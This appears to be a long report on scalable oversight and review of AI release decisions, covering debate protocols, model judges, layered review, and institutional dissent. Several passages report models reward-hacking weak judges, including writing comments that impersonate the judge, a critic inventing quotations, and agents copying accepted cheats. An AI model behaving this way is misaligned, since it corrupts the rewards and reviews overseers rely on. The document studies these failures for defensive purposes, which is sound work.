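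An honest prover who can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument can always win. If the prover is dishonest, the estimator can avoid losing on average over many questions, whether or not the argument is stable. The estimator's work is comparable to the prover's only when there are few subclaims, because the bound contains a factor of 2³ᵠ for *q* subclaims, which is about a billion for ten. The first version of the main theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026.

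*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice again splits her claim into subclaims. Bob can now either choose one to debate further or show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses at once.

If Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her when the majority is actually against her, about a quarter of those 66 must be false, so Bob has a good chance of finding a false one by checking at random. If she says that 50 of 99 support her, a single false paper would overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can reject that second argument as too sensitive to a single error.

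The chance of catching a lie in one run is at least 1/ρᵈ, where *d* is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance is at least 1 in 64, so about 190 runs are enough for a 95% chance of catching the lie. Checking every branch of a three-level tree with 99 subclaims at each step would take nearly a million checks.

This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for both sides whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that returns answers, as all earlier debate theory does. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) point out in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* that formal analyses of debate take the human's judgements as the definition of what is correct. The theorems therefore do not account for errors that every judge shares.

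### Amplification and recursive reward modelling

Two related methods also use easier judgements to reach harder ones. In iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by combining AI systems' answers to easier ones. Developers train a new system to imitate the combined answers, then repeat the process with harder questions. In recursive reward modelling, AI systems trained on simpler evaluation tasks help people evaluate more difficult work, and those evaluations become the training reward for the next system.

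Someone still has to combine the partial answers. Barnes and Christiano thought obfuscated arguments might limit amplification as well as debate. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges could flag some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on single steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Debate before human and model judges

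Earlier experiments on debate had mixed results. Many asked a judge questions about a story that only the debaters could read. In that setting, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a modest gain from training the debaters. But *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, notes that when nothing is hidden from a weak model judge, debate does not significantly outperform asking the judge directly. People who review a memo can usually read whatever the debaters can, so tests without hidden information are more relevant.

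*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five such experiments with 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technical developments, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement. In the basic debate experiment, participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic.

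| What people did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then voted as a group | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Read a debate, then voted with weights for confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The single adviser argued for the true statement in half the cases and the false one in the other half. The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the comparison between methods is less certain. Judging from the percentages, the debate group had 92 people and the adviser group had 80, and with so few people a nine-point gap between the final scores could easily be chance. The two voting results also come from reanalysing individual answers, not from separate experiments.

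Discussing the question after the debate did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in the groups that did so. Confidence was more useful for identifying correct answers. Among all those who had read a debate on the question, 61.3% were right, compared with 75.0% of the roughly a quarter who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100.

Model judges showed no reliable gain from debate. When the researchers planted no belief in the models beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had less to add. When the researchers planted a true or false belief, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly and the other large models barely changed. The three small open models lost 8 to 11 points on average,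 depending on how the researchers planted the belief.

Carro and colleagues also put model judges on panels. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, the only judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, while the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it just 17.7% of the time. In panels of different models, the only correct judge gave up its answer 18.7% of the time and the only incorrect judge corrected its answer 25.8% of the time. This reversal was clear only in panels of seven, and the judges in those mixed panels also had different personas, so the mix of models may not explain it. Forcing single-model panels to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

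These results support several choices in layered review, including separate first verdicts, mixed panels and no pressure to agree. They also suggest that people should judge important disputes. But nobody knows whether the human advantage carries over to memos, because the statements tested were short factual claims that the researchers wrote themselves.

### Cooperation between advisers

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced the contest with cooperation. Two advisers start with different answers and look for the crux, which is the premise or step their disagreement depends on. After each exchange, either may adopt the other's answer. The judge then reads the discussion and decides.

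The test used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which one adviser was right and the other wrong. Two weak model judges were right 19.6% of the time alone, 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. They were right 57.0% of the time after reading separate advice from both advisers, with no exchange between them, so much of disagreement resolution's gain over debate came from removing the debate.

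On average, the better adviser in each pair started with the right answer on 64.6% of the questions, so a judge who always followed that adviser would have done slightly better than 62.1%. The judge would need to know which adviser was better, but a qualification test could show that.

The method also assumes that the advisers follow instructions and reason reliably. Jiang and colleagues use the term "agreement trap" for cases where both advisers settle on the wrong answer. The advisers agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one judge accepted their shared answer 605 out of 607 times. Most of the wrong verdicts must therefore have been agreement traps. The method's advantage over debate disappeared with stronger judges, who could learn more from the arguments on each side.

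Resolving disagreements as the last step in reviewing a memo would be risky. If the specialist who noticed the shared assumption adopted a colleague's view, the panel would look unanimous and tier 3 would see no reason to worry.

### Debate as a training signal

A developer can also use a judge's verdicts to reward a stronger model. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) measured how accurate such rewards are. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker judge decided whether it was correct. In the baseline, the same judge heard only from the model that had produced the solution.

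Debate raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two. The score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just repeating them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but a developer could check whether both conditions hold before relying on a critic. A single critique with no further rounds provided almost all of the benefit.

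Training puts more pressure on the judge because the model can learn what the judge gets wrong. This is called judge hacking. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with fixed model judges as the only source of reward. The table shows the results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model on problems outside its training set.

| Judge's size | Answers the judge accepted, before and after | Answers that were correct, before and after |
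|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7 billion | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

When the reward came from correct answers instead, accuracy rose by about five points. Better judges were fooled less, although Wang could not fully separate the effect of the judge's quality from that of the gap between judge and model. One accepted solution was fluent and correct until its last line, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

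In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent can protect the judge from reward hacking. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with a weaker model as the judge. In ordinary training, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. One of the tricks it learned was to write comments that impersonated the judge. In debate training, the same model also played a critic that received more reward when the judge rejected the solution.

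With the critic, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for ordinary training and 77.3% for training on the correct answers, so debate recovered about 45% of the gap between those two. Staying accurate for longer was probably more important than the two-point gain in peak accuracy, because without an answer key a developer can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

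The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. Without a word limit, it wrote long critiques and won on almost every problem. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default. Limits of up to 150 words kept the game balanced, but they could prevent a critic from explaining a subtle error. When the judge was weaker, a rebuttal from the other side helped. Debate training was slower and more expensive than ordinary training, and nobody has shown that its benefits extend to work without definite answers.

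### Point-by-point comparison

| | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Layered review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | A training signal | Advice for a weak judge | A decision with a lasting record |
| Assumption about the judge | Can settle the last disputed point correctly | Can rely on the advisers when they agree | Has passed a test on memos with known flaws |
| Losing argument | Has no role after the verdict | Usually disappears when an adviser changes sides | Stays with the memo as a dissent |
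| Reopening a decision | No rule for it | No rule for it | Appeals, triggers and dated revisits |
| Cost | About 600 words to read per debate in the experiment with 507 people | Up to five exchanges between two models | About $60 at tier 1 and 16 hours of specialists' time at tier 2 |
| Guarantee | Theorems for stable arguments and a correct judge | A theorem that it beats debate if the judge is weak and the advisers' confidence is accurate | None |

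The difference in purpose affects how much error is tolerable. A training signal can be useful if it rewards honesty on average over thousands of questions. A release decision happens once, and even at the best human result, 65.3%, more than a third of verdicts would be wrong. But tier 2 review is far too slow and expensive to provide thousands of rewards.

A developer using debate could preserve the losing side's arguments by saving every transcript. The developer could also let people appeal verdicts and link each verdict to the decisions that rely on it. These are the main parts of layered review, and nothing in the rules of debate prevents adding them.

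The theorems about debate are an advantage, but they cover only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments, all accurate enough to pass, and use that choice to influence what else the judge comes to believe. In the paper's model, the information a debater passes on this way can grow with every round. The same risk applies to layered review, where later readers see the dissents and replies as well as the decision.

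### Whether debate would catch the shared assumption

Debate gives an opponent a reason to look for what the ten studies have in common, because pointing out that they all assume a stable character could win the debate. An ordinary reviewer gains nothing by finding this. But the opponent has to think of the assumption, and the judge has to see why it matters. If the debaters are two copies of one model, both may take the assumption for granted, and then neither will raise it.

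The formal protocols don't solve this problem because they begin with an agreed rule for combining the subclaims. Li and colleagues require that correct answers to the subclaims always lead to the correct answer to the main claim, and they assume people can easily check this. Suppose the rule is that the successor model is safe if at least six of the ten studies are competent and reassuring. All ten are, so if the model is scheming, the mistake is in the rule and Bob has no false subclaim to attack.

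The protocols become more useful when the subclaims include the assumption. For example, each subclaim could be that a study shows how the model behaves in ordinary use. If there is a 10% chance that the model has no stable character, there is a 10% chance that all ten subclaims fail together. If each subclaim instead had an independent 10% chance of failing, the chance that at least five fail, enough to overturn the rule, would be only 0.16%.

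The bound from stability holds even if the errors aren't independent. When all ten subclaims are true and the rule needs six of them, ρ is 2, so the chance that the conclusion is wrong is at most 20%, which is ρ times the 10% error rate for each subclaim. With a hundred studies and a simple majority rule, ρ would still be 2, so the limit would still be 20%. To guarantee the memo's figure of 0.02%, each subclaim could have at most a 0.01% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who applied this test would not accept the 0.02% figure just because there were more studies of the same kind.

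Prover-estimator debate can also represent the problem directly, because the estimator, Bob, gives probabilities for combinations of subclaims. He can assign a 10% chance to all ten subclaims failing at once, but only if he suspects a common cause.

Layered review at least puts the question to tier 2 reviewers directly, but nobody has shown that either method catches an assumption that everyone involved has overlooked.

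### Using debate inside layered review

The two methods can be combined by holding a debate only on the point that a dissent identifies. In the running example, the point would be whether a scheming model could have passed all ten studies. The debate could work as follows:

1. One model presents the dissent in up to 150 words and another defends the memo at the same length. Both have to cite passages that readers can check.
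2. Three specialists record a verdict and a confidence rating before they read the exchange, and again afterwards. They do not discuss it.
3. The coordinator combines the final verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, and attaches both arguments to the dissent.

Each part has some support, but nobody has tested the combination, and none of the evidence comes from memos. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit in the programming and logic experiments, word limits prevented the critic from dominating in training, and separate votes weighted by confidence did best among human judges. AgentAuditor, which compares reasoning only where it diverges, did well on mathematics problems.

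If each specialist spends half an hour on the debate, it takes an hour and a half of specialist time in total, so it could replace the two-hour preliminary check of an appeal. The result should not close the dissent, because judges were still often wrong in the best of these experiments. A clear win for the dissent would justify a full tier 2 review or a hold, and a clear loss would move the dissent down the queue.

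Reviewers who disagree without knowing why could also borrow the search for a crux. They would write down the premise that divides them but keep their separate verdicts, which avoids the agreement trap. Jiang and colleagues' experiment supports this only indirectly, because its advisers could also change their answers.

Tier 2 could adopt the October 2026 protocol's right to reject an argument for being too sensitive to its assumptions. As a starting point, it could narrow a memo's conclusion whenever a change of one percentage point in the probability of a single assumption multiplies the estimated risk by more than ten, though this threshold is a guess. The ten-study memo fails this test because a 1% chance that the model lacks a stable character raises the estimated risk from 0.02% to about 0.27%.

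Random checks could provide a limited guarantee for the factual part of a memo. Zhang and colleagues describe a person who checks small, randomly chosen parts of a claim and accepts it after enough of them pass. Their error bounds hold even if the person sometimes makes mistakes. If the memo misreports one of its ten studies, the single spot check proposed for tier 2 has a 10% chance of catching the error, and checking five different studies raises that to 50%.

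More checks also create more chances to reject a sound memo by mistake. Suppose a memo makes hundreds of factual statements and a tenth of them are false. A person must check 29 random statements to have at least a 95% chance of finding a false one. If that person wrongly fails 1% of true statements, a memo with no false statements would pass all 29 checks only 75% of the time. A failed check should therefore lead to a second look before anyone rejects the memo.

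Critics trained through debate might eventually serve as tier 1 reviewers, but they should first have to pass the same qualification test as any other reviewer, including the requirement to approve sound memos. By the end of training, the critic in the study by Kenton and colleagues rarely conceded that a solution was correct, even when instructed to confirm correct ones. With a weakened judge, it also invented quotations. A reviewer that behaved this way would make good dissents hard to find among the bad ones.

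## Which features of courts depend on accountable people

Courts developed their procedures for human judges, and layered review gives many of the same jobs to models. Models can write reasons, work in separate panels and record dissents. Precedent, independence and the losing side's stake in the result all change when models are involved. Final responsibility, legitimacy and protection from retaliation depend on people who can be named, questioned and removed.

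### Reasons, panels and dissents

Written reasons help in review because someone can check them. If a reviewer writes that all ten studies assume a stable character, anyone can read the studies to verify this, whether the reviewer is a person or a model.

In court, people also want the stated reasons to be the ones that produced the decision. Cox (2026) calls this an "aligned explanation" in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, a law article about whether people have a right to a human judge. Critics of AI judges object that nobody can confirm that a model's stated reasons produced its decision. Cox replies that human judges often fail to give aligned explanations too, even when they are honest and know their own minds. They may have normative uncertainty, meaning they know the facts and the law but are still unsure what they ought to do.

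Suppose a member of tier 3 has to decide whether to accept a 0.5% chance that the successor model is scheming. The member thinks there is a 70% chance that the model's benefits justify this risk and a 30% chance that accepting it would be a serious wrong. If the wrong would be ten times as bad as a justified release would be good, the expected value of releasing the model is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so the member should refuse. A written opinion that only called the risk unacceptable would misdescribe this reasoning, because the member thinks the risk is probably acceptable.

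Cox's argument removes one reason for preferring human judges, but it doesn't show that models explain themselves well. It also supports asking reviewers for probabilities, which show doubts that a confidently written opinion would leave out.

Separate panels are easier to arrange with models than with people. A developer can start each reviewer in a new session, while human colleagues may discuss a memo over lunch. Separate sessions don't remove the errors that models share, however. A model can also dissent without risking a career, although it may drop the objection too easily when others disagree.

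### Rerunning the same judge

A developer can erase a model's memory of a case and have it hear the case again with the arguments in a different order, which a court can't do with a judge. Experiments show why developers should repeat cases this way.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much a model judge's decision depends on who argues the case. The study used 15 appeals on which real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. In each trial, a judge read the facts and one argument for each side, written by different advocates, and chose a winner. There were 24,000 trials and 20 judges, some of which were the same model with different amounts of reasoning.

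The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each would win about half the time if the quality of the argument made no difference. They measured persuadability as:

|m₁ − m₂| / 2n

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two advocates' wins and *n* is the number of trials between them. The score is the distance from an even split, so it is 0.25 when one advocate wins 75% of the time. On average, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

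Some of the stronger advocates' lead may be deserved, because they may find better legal points. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had two copies of the same advocate argue against each other and gave one copy a summary of the arguments from the real case. That copy won more often in all eight match-ups, but usually by a small margin. The content of the arguments therefore mattered, though the study can't show how much of the lead was deserved. The two law graduates who compared pairs of arguments agreed on which was more persuasive in only 100 of 180 pairs.

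A low persuadability score isn't always a good sign, since a judge that chooses at random also scores close to zero. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning had the lowest average score, but it changed its decision in 58% of trials when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its decision least often, in 11% of trials.

Ordinary randomness might explain that 11%, but it doesn't explain all the changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning gave its usual answer 97% of the time when it saw no arguments, so two such runs would differ at most about 6% of the time, but reversing the order changed 18% of its decisions.

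Most of the judges were models from 2025, and newer models may be steadier. Suttle (2026), in *Judge Dread?*, adds that nobody knows whether human judges are less persuadable, because finding out would require experimenting on them. When the judge is a model, the developer can run that experiment on every disputed memo.

The developer could run the model judge four times on the short exchange over a dissent described in the previous section. Two models take turns defending the memo and the dissent, and the judge reads each pairing in both orders. If all four verdicts match, neither the order nor the choice of advocate is likely to explain them. If they differ, a specialist decides the point. A judge that picked at random would give four matching verdicts one time in eight. A judge that made the same mistake every time would always pass this check, so matching verdicts don't show that the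 answer is right.

The developer can also test whether a verdict depends on one of the ten studies by removing that study and asking a fresh copy of the judge to decide again. If the developer later discovers that a judge was biased, it can have a corrected judge decide all the affected memos again.

Seeing its own earlier decision can also make a model more or less likely to reverse it. Suttle and Lillis first asked each judge to decide a case without arguments, then gave it an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with more reasoning reached the opposite decision 11% of the time when it did not see its first answer and 55% of the time when it did. GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning reversed less often when it saw its first answer, 11% of the time instead of 17%. When reviewers give a final verdict after a discussion, the coordinator should therefore also ask a fresh copy of each model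 for a verdict, and treat any difference as a reason to look again.

### Precedent, independence and the losing side

Precedent leads courts to decide similar cases alike, which lets people plan. A developer can get much of this consistency by using the same model with the same instructions, even if the model never sees an earlier decision. But that model will also repeat its mistakes, and the consistency may end when the developer replaces the model.

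Showing model reviewers many past approvals is risky, because agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats they had seen a reviewer accept. A new panel should therefore treat an earlier memo as an argument it may reject. Rules that tier 3 sets, such as the cost ratio for holds, should bind the lower tiers until tier 3 changes them.

US federal judges are independent partly because they normally keep their posts for life and Congress can't cut their pay while they serve. A model has no job or salary to protect, but its developer controls its training and instructions and decides when to replace it. Its independence therefore depends on limiting what people can do to it. The team that wants a memo approved should not be able to choose the reviewing models or edit their prompts. Someone outside that team should approve and record any change to the models or prompts.

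The losing side's stake in the outcome is harder to replace. Shavell's account of appeals relies on losers who know something about the court's mistake and care enough to act. A developer can assign a model to criticize a memo, or reward it for winning debates, but the model then objects because that is its task. The engineers and researchers affected by the decision still need a way to appeal.

### The case for a human final decision

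Some arguments for human judges are about ability. Paar (2026) argues that judging involves more than producing legal texts, and that AI systems lack the necessary evaluative skill and understanding of society. This argument weakens as models improve. Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that people should not delegate judging to AI because its decisions lack a normative rationale, an objection that depends less on accuracy.

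Cox thinks the opposing view, that people are entitled to the better decision whether it comes from a person or a machine, rests on two mistaken assumptions. The first is that the people who build the machine know what "better" means. The second is that if they don't, they can pick one standard and build it in. In the tier 3 example, picking the more probable view would mean releasing the model, while taking account of the stakes would mean refusing. A machine built to pick the more probable view would make the same mistake on every similar memo.

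Cox thinks that whether machines decide should depend on how much to settle at once, which she calls the "scope of choice." She compares it to choosing between following a diet and ordering each meal separately. Self-driving cars need rules that cover many situations because there is no time to deliberate in a crash. Courts exist partly to face hard cases, and each new case can raise doubts about a principle that had seemed settled.

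By this reasoning, a developer can use one fixed rule to sort 100 memos a month, most of which have modest consequences. Release decisions are rarer, and each may raise a new question about acceptable risk, so people should decide them individually.

Accountability is the strongest reason for leaving release decisions to people. Suttle argues that letting AI models make public decisions would remove the accountability that makes official power compatible with citizens' equal status. A developer is a private company, but its release decisions can also put the public at risk. If a release goes wrong, investigators can ask the members of tier 3 what they knew and why they went ahead, and the company's board can remove them. Investigators can also question a model, but it has no position to lose, and the developer may already have replaced it.

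A decision is not legitimate just because people are in charge of it. Three people chosen by a company have no public mandate to accept risks for everyone else. They can at least publish their reasons, include an outsider, and answer to courts and regulators.

### Reviewers who can only approve

A human's final decision means little if the person only has time to agree. In Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges “too persuadable”*, Suttle points out that a model used only for research and case analysis still shapes the decisions of judges who are short of time. Suttle also describes a new AI arbitration service whose chief technology officer says the human's job is to "review and validate the AI's output".

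Tier 3 could have the same problem. The ten-study memo and its sources come to about 150,000 words, or ten hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Each member has 16 hours, which leaves six for tier 2's findings, any new experiments and the decision. If release memos rose from two a month to ten with no extra staff, the members would have about three hours for each and could do little more than approve a summary.

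Skill is a separate problem. If a senior manager is less accurate than tier 2 on a difficult inference, the manager will usually be the one who is wrong when they disagree, so giving the manager the final word would make the result worse.

Tier 3 should therefore decide how much risk is acceptable and send technical doubts back to tier 2 as questions. It can refuse a release because of its own doubts, since a wrongful refusal usually does less harm than a wrongful release. Before it releases a model despite a tier 2 hold or dissent, each member who votes for release should respond to the objection in a signed, written answer.

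The board should also check how often tier 3 refuses a release or adds conditions. If a tenth of release memos deserved refusal, a careful tier 3 that reviewed 24 memos a year would still have about an 8% chance of refusing none. A year without a refusal is therefore a reason to examine tier 3's work, but it doesn't prove that tier 3 approves everything.

### How three US agencies handle staff dissent

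Three US government agencies have formal procedures for staff who disagree with official decisions. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses nuclear plants, accepts "differing professional opinions". NASA has a dissent process for its projects. The State Department has had a Dissent Channel for disagreements about foreign policy since 1971.

| | NRC | NASA | State Department |
|---|---|---|---|
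| First step | A panel reviews the opinion, and the dissenter can propose one of its members | Both sides write down the facts, their positions and their reasons | The dissenter sends a message to the Secretary's policy planning staff |
| Who must answer | The head of the office concerned, then a more senior official on appeal | The next level of management, and if necessary each level up to the Administrator | The policy planning staff, normally within 60 working days |
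| What happens to the record | The NRC can publish it if the dissenter asks, after removing sensitive material | It stays in the project's records | It stays inside the government |

Joram Hopenfeld raised concerns at the NRC in the early 1990s about cracked steam generator tubes in nuclear plants. A group from the agency's safety advisory committee reported in 2001 that some of his concerns had merit, and the NRC added work on them to its plans. Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon plant in California, got a faster answer. He argued in 2013 that the plant should shut down until its owner had shown that key equipment could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his argument on appeal in 2014, and the plant kept running.

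NASA strengthened its procedures for dissent after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. Engineers had wanted images of possible damage to the wing, but managers did not obtain them. Before a shuttle flight in July 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching because foam might break off the fuel tank. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them and gave his reasons, one of which was that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The flight ended safely, but a launch with a 1% chance of disaster ends safely 99 times in 100, so the outcome doesn't settle who was right.

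In July 2021, 23 staff at the US embassy in Kabul used the State Department's Dissent Channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. Kabul fell a month later. Secretary of State Antony Blinken said he had read the message and replied. When Congress demanded the message, the department resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissenters.

The State Department's rules forbid retaliation, but they can't prevent political pressure. In 2017, about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's travel ban. The White House press secretary said the diplomats should "either get with the program or they can go".

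These well-known cases show that a dissent can reach a senior official and get an answer without changing the decision, but not how often dissenters are right or how often they suffer for speaking up. A developer can also name an official to answer dissents by a deadline. For a dissent about a release memo, the answer should come before the release.

The Kabul dispute also shows that publication has a drawback. Dissents about memos should always be available to tier 3 and later panels, but the developer should ask staff members before publishing their names. An official outside the dissenter's chain of command should investigate any claim of retaliation. Model reviewers can't lose a job, but a developer can train them to object less, so the same official should check that no training reward depends on the number of dissents.

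### Outside assessors at Anthropic

Outside assessors have less to fear from a developer's managers than the developer's own staff do, and one has already published a disagreement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, examined the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models were low as of July 15. But it thought the models might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold by then.

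A judge who accepts the result of a case but not all the reasoning can write a concurrence. METR's disagreement is of this kind, and a review panel that recorded only votes against a decision would miss it. Reviewers who vote to accept a memo should also be able to use the dissent template.

One issue was how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the public report put the speed-up at "not yet" a factor of two, while the private version added that it might plausibly be more. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

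Anthropic expanded METR's access in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish all its evidence because some would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. According to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026), Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions.

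METR may disclose that Anthropic has redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. This right was important in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR still published its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

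Courts also keep some evidence secret, but a judge decides what to seal. Anthropic decides what to redact when its own work is under review. An assessor can reduce this problem by evaluating the redactions. METR (2026) did so in its March review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, after reading the unredacted version. Its criteria included how much Anthropic had removed and whether METR agreed with the stated reasons.

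A right to publish does not oblige anyone to reply, and the notice about redactions at the top of METR's November reviews doesn't mention a duty to answer. In practice, Anthropic has answered METR's questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, about the February 2026 report, drew on responses to more than two dozen of them.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, explained that METR had not meant to claim to audit companies or provide meaningful oversight. METR's November review, which came after Gyges wrote in September, shows that METR can disagree in public. But publishing a disagreement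 doesn't give METR the power to stop a release, so Gyges's objection about authority still applies.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that an assessor's verdict rests largely on judgement that outsiders can't check, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. Cotra therefore wants the evidence to be public. Where secrecy is necessary, she wants other assessors to be able to see the same material and repeat the tests. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, told reporters that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access.

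The outside member of tier 3 in layered review should have a fixed term, access that the developer can't withdraw because of a disagreement, and the freedom to publish a dissent. An official who had no part in the decision should handle redactions and give a reason for each one, and the dissenter should be able to say whether the missing material mattered. The other members of tier 3 should publish a reply within 30 days, in addition to the written answer they gave before the release.

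### Offices that people should hold

| Office | Holder | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 reviewer | Models | There are too many memos for people to check every study, and tier 2 can catch some of the errors |
| Tier 2 specialist | Two people, alongside a model | They are likely to make different mistakes from the models at tier 1 |
| Coordinator | A person, using software | This person decides which objections others see first and could bury an inconvenient one |
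| Tier 3 member | Three named people, one from outside the developer | They accept a risk for others and must answer for it |
| Guardian of the review process | A person who reports directly to the board | This person handles redactions and complaints of retaliation, and approves changes to model reviewers and their training |

The last office is an addition to the scheme. Without it, managers who want a release could weaken the review by changing a prompt, redacting an awkward finding or moving a dissenter to another job. The guardian should have no vote on memos and no bonus that depends on release dates. The board should be able to remove the guardian or a member of tier 3 only for stated reasons, which it should also give to the outside member.

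Models can help the people in all of these offices by searching for contrary evidence, drafting replies and pointing out unanswered objections. Cox also suggests using machines to help judges think through normative uncertainty. A model could show the members of tier 3 how their decision would change under different views of acceptable risk, but the members would still make the decision.

Tier 2 has human specialists because they may catch errors that models miss, and a developer can test whether that is still true. If models with different enough errors were better than the specialists at finding shared assumptions, they could replace one or both of them. A higher score would not qualify a model for tier 3, because the public would still need someone to answer for the release.

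## Testing the whole procedure with planted errors

Before relying on layered review, a developer can test it on memos with planted errors, which are flaws added on purpose to see whether review finds them. The qualification test described earlier uses planted errors to check reviewers one at a time. A trial of the whole procedure also shows whether dissents and appeals catch flaws that the first tier misses.

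Agreement with human reviewers is a weaker test than planted errors, partly because reviewers can share mistakes. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) points out that reviewers also fall back on cues such as small benchmark gains when they can't check everything. Testers who plant an error know the answer without relying on anyone's review score.

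### Reviewers that did not react to faulty reasoning

Dycke and Gurevych (2025) ran the closest published experiment, reported in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, and found that automatic reviewers were largely insensitive to faulty reasoning. They used 133 accepted papers on AI and language processing. A model mapped how each paper's results supported its conclusions and how those conclusions supported its main finding. It then broke one of these links and edited the text to match, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause or adding a 7% improvement that nobody had measured.

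This produced 391 flawed versions. Another 540 versions had only harmless changes, such as British spelling or a different layout. The reviewers included general models from 2024 and 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, and systems built for reviewing. Dycke and Gurevych compared each new review with the same reviewer's review of the original paper, looking at the number of comments about soundness, the share of positive statements and the overall score. No reviewer reacted significantly more to the flawed versions than to the harmless ones.

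To check these measures, they built an artificial reviewer by adding a comment about the flaw to an existing review and lowering its score. The measures detected the change clearly. But the artificial reviewer only paraphrased a fixed review, while the real ones wrote new reviews that varied a lot even after harmless edits, so the test could have missed small reactions. Three researchers also checked 92 flawed versions and judged that about 90% of the edits damaged the paper's soundness, though their agreement was low.

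### Results with newer models

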